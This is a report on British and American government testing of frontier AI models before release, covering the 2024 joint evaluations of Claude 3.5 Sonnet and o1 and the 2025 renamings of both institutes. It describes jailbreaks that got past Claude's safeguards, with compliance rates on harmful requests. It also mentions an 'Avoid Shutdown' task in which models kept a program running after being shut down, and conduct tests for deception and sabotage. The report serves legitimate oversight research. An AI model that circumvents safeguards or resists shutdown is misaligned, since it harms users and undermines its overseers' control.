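# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, after the US and UK safety institutes were renamed

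## Government testing before release and the institutes set up to do it

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates an AI model before the developer releases it to the public. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do this for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025; UK AISI is short for either name. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and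 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both institutes have depended on developers agreeing to give them access to models, and the developers decide what to release.

### How a test runs

A test begins when a developer gives evaluators access to a near-final model, which does not require handing over the model itself. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the British government first asked for the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which companies guard as their most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials then found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface and dropped the request.

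The evaluators had to type their questions into computers that the developer owned. Some researchers worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. TIME describes a compromise in which the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to put classified information into the models, and they use stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave the example of asking about a harmless virus, because a model that can design advanced experiments for that virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

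The access evaluators need depends on how the public will get the model. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, set out this principle in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). If the company will offer only a chatbot, evaluators should have at least the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), the testing has to cover fine-tuning. If the company will publish the whole model, evaluators need the whole model.

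The developer often also supplies a safeguards-off model, in which it has reduced or removed the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. This version is useful because evaluators cannot learn what a model knows about pathogens if it declines every question about them, and someone may find a way around the refusals after release.

Evaluators use several kinds of test. Question sets measure what a model knows. In red teaming, experts try to break the model's safeguards, according to techUK (2024), the British technology trade association. Uplift studies test whether a model helps a would-be attacker more than existing tools do; the AI Safety Institute named internet search as the comparison. In agent tasks, the model plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Evaluators also use a cyber range, which is a simulated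 computer network, to see how far the model can carry an attack.

After testing, the evaluators report their findings to the developer, which decides what to change and whether to release the model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says that the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not declare any system "safe". Irving told TIME that evaluations are too weak to rule out all risks with confidence, and that some of the experiments that would give more confidence can only be done inside the companies. A government test can therefore find a danger, but a clean result means only that the evaluators did not find one with the access and time they had.

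### Capability, safeguards and conduct

Three different things can be under test, and results on one say little about the others.

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated multi-step cyber-attacks, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of them from start to finish.

A safeguard test measures whether a developer's protections hold against someone trying to get past them. British and American evaluators jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude this way, and TIME reports that they could "routinely" circumvent its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals.

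A conduct test examines how a model behaves during legitimate work, with no malicious user involved. For instance, it may check whether the model deceives the people in charge of it. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Someone worried about terrorists or hostile states will care mostly about tests of capability and safeguards. Conduct tests address loss-of-control risk, the risk that a system acts against its operators' intentions and cannot readily be stopped. An institute could drop conduct tests entirely and still run a full programme on weapons and hacking, which is one reason outsiders learn little from the number of models tested alone.

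### Why governments wanted access and why developers gave it

Before 2023, the companies that built the most capable models were nearly the only ones testing them. In a speech reported by Tech Monitor, Rishi Sunak, then UK Prime Minister, objected that this left developers "marking their own homework". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results.

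Clifford gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee two arguments for a state role. The first was that companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them, since security agencies hold much of that knowledge in secret. The second was that competition discourages long testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, which Clifford thought responsible, but it could do so because it had no serious rival at the time. With rivals in the market, a company goes without customers for a new model during every month it spends testing. He expected the models of 2024 to have cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, whose training had reportedly cost about $60 million, and he told the MPs that not even their makers could say in advance what such models would be able to do.

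Governments also had a plainer political motive, since a government that cannot examine the technology has little say over it, whether it wants to regulate or to argue with the companies. More recently, this concern has also involved allies. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, governments around the world do not want to depend on the companies' claims or on classified US government assessments.

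The developers' motives are harder to document. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in Downing Street. They had recently signed a declaration that ranked the risks of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to TIME, Sunak asked them about it and left with a promise of access before release. Refusing would have been awkward. British officials later gave a more flattering explanation, reported by Hersey (2024) in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, that companies came forward because the institute was "world leading". Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, linked the companies' preference for voluntary tests to their wish to avoid strict rules in both countries. The companies also gave up little under the terms. They kept their model weights and the final decision on release,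 and they gained testers with knowledge they could not hire.

### Two institutes, one much larger

The British body grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team announced in April 2023 with £100 million. At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the government made the research half of the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, while the taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as policy work (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). In the institute's founding paper, the department promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. No Act of Parliament established the institute or guaranteed its funding. By May 2024 the technical team had more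 than 30 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*; the institute now gives a figure of over 100.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the same summit, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the two launches among the summit's main tangible outcomes. Sanger (2026) traces US AISI to an executive order of President Biden, which gave a small unit in the Commerce Department the job of writing standards for new models and testing them before release. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders, and Donald Trump cancelled this one, although the unit survived. The unit was also short of money. TIME put the British budget at around ten times the American one, which would make the American budget roughly £10 million, and reported that the American staff worked in "moldy offices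 in Maryland and Colorado".

On 1 April 2024 the US and UK governments signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written cooperation agreement that courts normally cannot enforce. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, told Parliament that the MOU would let the institutes develop a shared approach to evaluations, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). US AISI then had no testing agreement of its own with any developer; it reached its first two in August. Britain was the senior partner in nearly every respect, but most of the companies were American and so fell under US jurisdiction.

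### What the companies promised at Bletchley

Sunak told the summit that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Six days later, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine companies had agreed to work with governments, including their national security bodies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks.

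The UK government's published statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. Its participants say that working together on tests is important and that testing should take place before and after deployment. The statement lists ten companies (nine if Google and Google DeepMind count as one), but none of them commits to providing a particular model by a particular date. It also gives each government a role in ensuring that models "developed within their countries" are externally evaluated. Taken literally, that made the US government primarily responsible for seeing that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were evaluated, though other governments remained responsible for protecting their own citizens. Britain had a firmer claim in the promise of "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes, which Sunak announced in June 2023, but TIME reports that his staff were still working out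 what the phrase meant after the announcement.

In February 2024 the companies wanted to know how long the British tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report cited in Gale's *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (2024). The AI Safety Institute said early that year that it had begun pre-deployment testing but did not say which models it was testing. On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the science committee, asked Donelan in the Commons whether the institute had received the new models as agreed at Bletchley, and whether developers had changed any model at its request. She replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment and that the names were commercially sensitive, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). On whether any model had been changed,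 she said only that the government would expect "relevant action" where risks came to light.

A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) reported that three of four major developers had not given the UK AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it had requested. Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more cautious. Its *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the reported difficulties "if accurate, a major concern", and the MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, as LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman* (2024) reported.

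Both sides may have been right. TIME later learned from three people with knowledge of the matter that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release; two of them said it found no previously unknown significant risks. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models that had not yet launched. Donelan could therefore truthfully say that pre-release testing was happening, even if most of the early work was on models that were already public. The institute could not compel companies to cooperate, and according to TIME, officials thought it far more important to keep them friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access.

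### What it would mean for testing to continue, narrow or shift

Both governments have since taken "safety" out of the names of their institutes, raising the worry that the institutes dropped their safety work too. The simplest part to check is whether developers still give evaluators new models before release, but even here the record has gaps. A British minister said in October 2025 that UK AISI had tested over 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (2025). Three months later, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given access to their latest models, and the same minister declined to give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If no test of a model has been reported, either it wasn't tested or nobody announced the test.

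Testing can also continue but narrow, by covering fewer risks or fewer developers, or by publishing less. Britain's initial plans were broad. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named four areas for early evaluations: capabilities useful to attackers, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Clifford told MPs the same month that unacceptable bias was a safety risk. But the main exercise in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, and did not include harms to society. The institute was renamed nine months later, so the new name cannot explain every narrowing.

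Claims of a shift toward national security also need care, because national security was among the original reasons for testing. The founding paper included a promise to draw on defence and security specialists. Evidence of a shift would have to show that tests on weapons and hacking had grown as a share of the work while conduct or societal tests had shrunk, or that intelligence and defence agencies had taken over testing from a civilian institute. The two countries need to be assessed separately on each point. The US government can put pressure on developers that the UK government cannot, because most of them are American, but the British institute has had the larger budget.

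## The August 2024 agreements and the first joint tests

According to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to UK AISI before releasing it in June 2024, and UK AISI tested the model and passed the results to US AISI. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed an MOU with US AISI, the institute's first such agreements.

### What the two companies agreed to

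Each memorandum would give US AISI access to the company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with UK AISI. Access after release was useful because evaluators could return to a model once the deadline for pre-release testing had passed.

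NIST only summarised the memoranda in its announcement, and it is unclear whether anyone has published the full texts. The summary doesn't define a "major" model or give a minimum period of access. It also mentions no duty to publish results, no power for the institute to delay a release and no penalty for a company that withholds a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

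NIST said the agreements built on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the Biden administration.

### How the institutes ran the tests

By the end of 2024 the two institutes had published technical reports on two joint tests. The first was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October under the same name as the June version, and the second was of OpenAI's o1. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that each ran its own tests and that they worked together on methods and interpretation. Staff tried the tests on a practice set of tasks, corrected prompts and software that were holding the model back, and then ran the full set. They gave the developer their initial findings before release. They did all of this during a "limited period of access",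 and neither report gives its length.

In many of the tests, the evaluators ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replied with a proposed action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the record. This repeated until the model succeeded or reached its message limit.

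For hacking tasks, the institutes reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, because a hacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. The success rate for a single attempt, Pass@1, is lower.

The institutes ran the same tasks on models that the public could already use, which they called reference models. They compared the new version of Claude with its June version, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September. If a new model does no better than these, its release probably adds little to what an attacker already has.

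### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Claude test covered four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards.

For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks, such as interpreting DNA sequences or correcting a laboratory protocol. It chose five of the eight parts, with 1,166 questions. For the questions on sequences and cloning, it gave the model bioinformatics software, since the human experts in the comparison had also used tools. With it, Claude scored slightly above the experts on sequences. It scored about the same as them on reading tables, and well below them on cloning, protocols and figures. The test measured usefulness in ordinary research and did not cover knowledge of biological weapons. The evaluators wrote that studies of people doing real laboratory work could better indicate the practical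 effect. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

The cyber tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. UK AISI had 47 challenges, 32 written privately and 15 from a public competition. Expert reviewers graded each one by the skill it required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The scale went up to well-resourced nation states, but few challenges were above apprentice level and none reached the two nation-state levels.

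Claude solved 90% of the 29 non-expert challenges and 36% of the 14 apprentice ones, compared with 82% and 29% for its June version. The apparent gain at apprentice level was one challenge, with five solved instead of four. UK AISI's experts also gave the model hints on some challenges it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed. On one of the harder ones, it consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not complete the cryptographic part even with hints.

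US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions, and allowed up to 100 messages per attempt. With ten attempts per challenge, Claude solved 32.5% and the best reference model solved 35%. On single attempts, Claude's rate was 26.5% and the best reference model's was 25.8%. The evaluators reported that these differences were smaller than the measurement error.

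US AISI tested Claude's AI development skills on nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public set of problems in which an agent tries to make a machine-learning program more accurate or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result. Claude averaged 57% over five attempts per task, each limited to 60 messages. The best reference model scored 48% in the report's summary and 46% in its results table, and US AISI did not find Claude's lead statistically significant.

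UK AISI used 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, just over half of them adapted from METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models. The tasks take human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. UK AISI disclosed that it had run some tasks fewer times than it intended, and that it might have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

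The safeguard tests gave the clearest result. UK AISI tested the new model with an unaltered jailbreak that it had developed against the June version. On a selection from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 77.8% of the time on a single attempt and with 97.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, so UK AISI also tried this one on harmless graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%. When the model was working as an agent with tools, another simple attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

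US AISI tried four jailbreaks and had an AI model grade how helpful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. With each jailbreak, at least half scored 4 or 5. The grader was a non-public version of the upgraded Claude without the usual refusals, because an ordinary model might have declined to read the material. Staff first calibrated it against 50 answers they had marked by hand. US AISI therefore had some access to a model without safeguards in 2024, although the report mentions it only as a grader.

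UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined actor. Both institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' systems, and that developers can also prevent misuse through measures outside the model, which the institutes had not tested. Anthropic had the initial findings before it released the model on 22 October, but the institutes did not report whether the company changed anything in response. Weak safeguards also matter less on a model with modest capabilities, and tests in the other three domains had found little that existing models could not already do.

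### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their test results on 18 December. The tests covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) does not explain why. The institutes tested a version that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one, so a safeguard test would have revealed little about the released model.

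The version the evaluators received also often failed to call tools or format its output correctly, so they had to adjust their prompts and add simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. UK AISI wrote that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities.

The reference models were the same as before, plus the upgraded Claude. The main scores from the US AISI and UK AISI tests of Claude and o1 follow. "Best reference" is the highest score among the reference models in the same exercise.

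| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference | o1 | Best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI, 40 Cybench challenges (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI, non-expert cyber challenges (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI, apprentice cyber challenges (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US AISI, machine-learning tasks (average score) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
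| UK AISI, software engineering (success rate) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI, general reasoning (success rate) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The o1 report gives two figures for the apprentice challenges, 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* uses 36%. The report includes 13 challenges at this level, and no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

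The tool problems may explain part of o1's weak result in software engineering. In one family of tasks, the agent had to use tools that might be broken and notice when they were. o1 succeeded on 24% of single attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview.

In biology, o1 scored about the same as human experts on reading tables and below them on the other four parts of LAB-Bench. US AISI then asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score to the experts' level. It also removed the answer choices from 200 of the sequence questions. The models' scores generally fell, so the multiple-choice format had inflated them, though many of the wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. US AISI said it remained uncertain how o1's biological capabilities would translate into real-world risk. UK AISI again withheld its findings.

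Neither exercise tested what the models would do unprompted. The closest was "Avoid Shutdown", a task in UK AISI's tests of o1. The agent had to make sure a program kept writing a value to a file after the agent was shut down, even if an adversary tried to stop the program. o1 succeeded on 11% of single attempts and the upgraded Claude on 21%. UK AISI had told the models to do this and scored it as software engineering, so the results reflect only what they could do on request.

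### One result worked through

The largest apparent advance in the o1 test was the 45% on Cybench, ten points above the best reference model.

Each model attempted each of the 40 challenges ten times, and o1 solved 18 (45%) at least once. The upgraded Claude and o1-preview each solved 14 (35%). On single attempts, the gap between o1 and Claude was about half as wide, with o1 at 34.5% and Claude at 29.8%.

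o1 solved 18 challenges, including all 15 that the reference models had solved between them. The other three were all in cryptography. o1 solved one of these in every attempt, another in three attempts out of ten, and the last in only one out of ten. Without that one success, its score would have been 42.5%.

The institutes gave each score a standard error, which estimates how much the score might have differed with another set of similar challenges. The standard error was 8 points for o1 and 7.6 for the two best reference models, so the ranges within one standard error overlap, at 37% to 53% for o1 and about 27% to 43% for the others. On these 40 challenges, o1 solved everything the others had solved and three more. A different set of 40 might have shown a smaller gap or none, especially if it had included less cryptography.

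According to the competition records, 16 of the 40 challenges each took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. No model solved any of those 16.

The result may understate what o1 could do, because the model was still solving challenges as it approached the 100-message limit, after the other models had mostly levelled off, and the tested version had trouble with its tools. Nor does the result show that o1 would help a real attacker. Cybench tests mainly whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a small, self-contained system. It does not cover tricking employees, writing malware to order or moving through a company's network undetected. NIST concluded that o1 was largely on par with the reference models, except for its additional capabilities in cryptography.

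### Why later scores cannot be compared with these

These numbers are now only of historical interest. In 2024 the best model failed every challenge that had taken a good human team an hour and a half, but by spring 2026 GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated multi-step attack.

Even within 2024, scores from different reports were not directly comparable. The November and December reports both used the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fixed public release, as a reference model. It averaged 46% on US AISI's machine-learning tasks in the November report and 30% in the December one. Between the reports, US AISI raised the number of attempts from five to ten and changed the limits on each attempt. It also reported results for eight tasks instead of nine, but this explains little of the drop, since the model's November average on the same eight was 44%. Changing the test could therefore shift a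 score by more than most of the differences between models in either report.

The two reports are more useful as a record of which risks the institutes covered and how much they told the public. On release day, the public learned only that the institutes had tested the models. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test, along with a separate assessment by METR. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) confirms the government evaluations but says they are "not included in this report".

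The institutes published their findings 28 days after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. The technical reports run to 47 and 34 pages and include task counts, results for individual tasks, error estimates and known faults in the tests. The Claude report also includes the full instructions US AISI gave its automated grader. The institutes withheld the UK biology results and the details of the jailbreaks. Both reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate for release.

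### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, the day after the Claude results came out, US AISI announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members came from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) also lists the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the Energy Department's national laboratories. One of these laboratories, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), sent two representatives. PNNL (2024) reported that US AISI would chair the group and linked it to the National Security Memorandum on AI, a presidential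 directive.

Some of the same agencies helped to test o1. NIST credits experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for help with the cyber evaluations, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for help with biology. The cyber experts read records of what the models had done and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. NIST does not mention TRAINS in this account, so it is unclear whether the help came through the taskforce. NIST credits only staff from the two institutes in its account of the Claude test, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

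The TRAINS taskforce was set up before the US institute was renamed CAISI. Security agencies were already helping to test commercial models before the renaming, while Biden was president, so their presence in later tests is not evidence that the renaming brought them in. TRAINS also continued after the renaming. When NIST (2026) announced a further round of agreements with developers in May 2026, it described the taskforce as a regular channel for feedback from evaluators across government.

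### The baseline at the end of 2024

- Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements with US AISI, and the institutes had published one joint test of a model from each.
- Both tests covered cyber, biology, and software and AI development. Only the Claude test covered safeguards, and neither covered conduct or harms to society such as bias.
- The evaluators had access before release for an unstated period and gave the developer their initial findings before the launch.
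- The institutes published full technical reports within four weeks of release, except for the UK biology findings.

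## The two renamings of 2025 and what they changed on paper

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). US AISI survived the revocation, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

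But the institute soon lost its leaders. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February after a year, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She had overseen its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and its work with similar bodies abroad.

### Vance in Paris

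Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's view of AI on 11 February, at a summit in Paris. The summit belonged to the series that began at Bletchley Park, but the organisers now called it the AI Action Summit. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, he qualified this by saying that not "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

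Several tasks the American institute received that summer match complaints Vance made in the speech. He objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, insisted that AI stay free from "ideological bias", and warned other countries against technology from authoritarian states. Neither the US nor the UK signed the summit's declaration. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2025) that the administration had left US AISI's staff out of the summit.

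### Britain renames its institute

Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described its staff as scientists who were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and who wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He said their work did not cover free speech or deciding "what counts as bias or discrimination".

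Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office to study crimes including fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier models, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Earlier in the speech he had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. The government would share the results of this testing with allies but could not discuss them publicly, so wider testing would not necessarily mean more published results.

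The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns but does not mention loss of control. In the speech, however, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments had to avoid it "at all costs". Kyle (2025) raised it again ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

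Kyle also wrote in the letter that his department was covering work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. He did not describe either programme as testing frontier models before release, and he named no one else who would check unreleased models for bias.

Officials were inconsistent about how much was changing. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of the British approach to AI. In the same document, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the written statement of 24 February, describes national security's role as existing already, with the words "will continue to be".

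The table below compares the institute's remit before and after the renaming. The earlier remit comes from the 2023 founding paper and the institute's own account of its tests in May 2024.

| Subject | UK AISI before February 2025 | UK AISI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | In the tests reported in May 2024 | "chemical and biological weapons" | Kept |
| Cyber | In the tests reported in May 2024 | "carry out cyber-attacks" | Kept |
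| Crime | No dedicated team | "criminal misuse team" | Added |
| Bias and fairness | Named in 2023 among harms to society | "will not focus on bias" | Dropped |
| Free speech | Not one of the four areas named in 2023 | "or freedom of speech" ruled out | Unclear |
| Loss-of-control risk | One of the four areas named in 2023 | "undermine human control" | Kept |
| Other societal effects | Manipulation named in 2023 | Manipulation not mentioned | Unclear |
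| Foreign models | Known tests were of American companies' models | "wherever they come from" | Added |
| Standards | Shared approach to evaluations with the US | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| International role | 2024 memorandum with the US | Results shared "with our allies" | Kept |

Ruling out free speech was odd, because the government had not listed it as an area of testing. The other societal effects are harder to judge. Meyer wrote that Britain had explicitly stopped work on disinformation as well as bias, but neither the press release nor Kyle's speech contains the word "disinformation". Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life". That might cover disinformation from a hostile state, but it is hard to read as covering a model that manipulates its users with no attacker involved.

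### Threatened layoffs and new instructions in Washington

Within a week of the Munich speech, the American institute appeared close to collapse. On 19 February Axios reported that NIST, which had about 3,400 employees, was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff of its semiconductor programme. The cuts targeted employees on probation, which typically lasts a year at American agencies. US AISI was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, according to Meyer. Axios described the institute as "gutted", though the dismissals were still only planned. It is not clear how many of the institute's staff eventually lost their jobs.

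Meyer collected objections from three advocacy groups. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". The quoted objections were about security and competition rather than bias or harm to society, and the administration would use the same terms that summer to explain why it was keeping the institute.

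The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, also seemed to want to keep it. At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's scientists for their understanding of AI. He wanted a "light-touch model" of government standards for AI, based on NIST's existing approach to cybersecurity.

In March, NIST changed its instructions to the outside researchers in US AISI's consortium. NIST had launched the consortium in February 2024, with more than 200 member organisations, to develop methods for evaluating and improving AI safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024). Smith (2025), citing Wired, wrote that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output, while the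 new one prioritised "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Smith connected this to a late-January executive order in which Trump called for AI systems free from ideological bias.

This is the clearest deletion in the American record, but it applied to partners' research. The institute's own staff tested the unreleased models, and their joint tests in 2024 had not covered bias. The consortium continued after the renaming with more than 280 organisations, according to Tech Policy Press.

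### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

On 3 June Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI, and gives it six tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards
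- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- assess American and adversary AI systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system
- coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
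- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help to secure American "dominance" of international AI standards

The second task covers pre-deployment testing of American models. Lutnick directed CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three were familiar from 2024 or close to risks that were. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" could make it harder to include loss of control, since much of the concern there is about what more capable systems might do in future. Lutnick mentioned covert behaviour by an AI system only in the task on adversaries' AI, and did not ask CAISI to check whether an American model deceives the people in charge of it.

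In the statement, Lutnick also didn't specify whether the voluntary agreements and evaluations should cover models before or after release. The 2024 memoranda had covered access at both stages. CAISI could complete all six of its tasks by testing models that were already on sale.

Lutnick's comments were harsher than the task list. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said CAISI would ensure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory". The complaint was also strange because US AISI's agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no known power to limit anyone.

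The renamed institute, CAISI, remained part of NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would still evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems but pay more attention to their commercial potential.

### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

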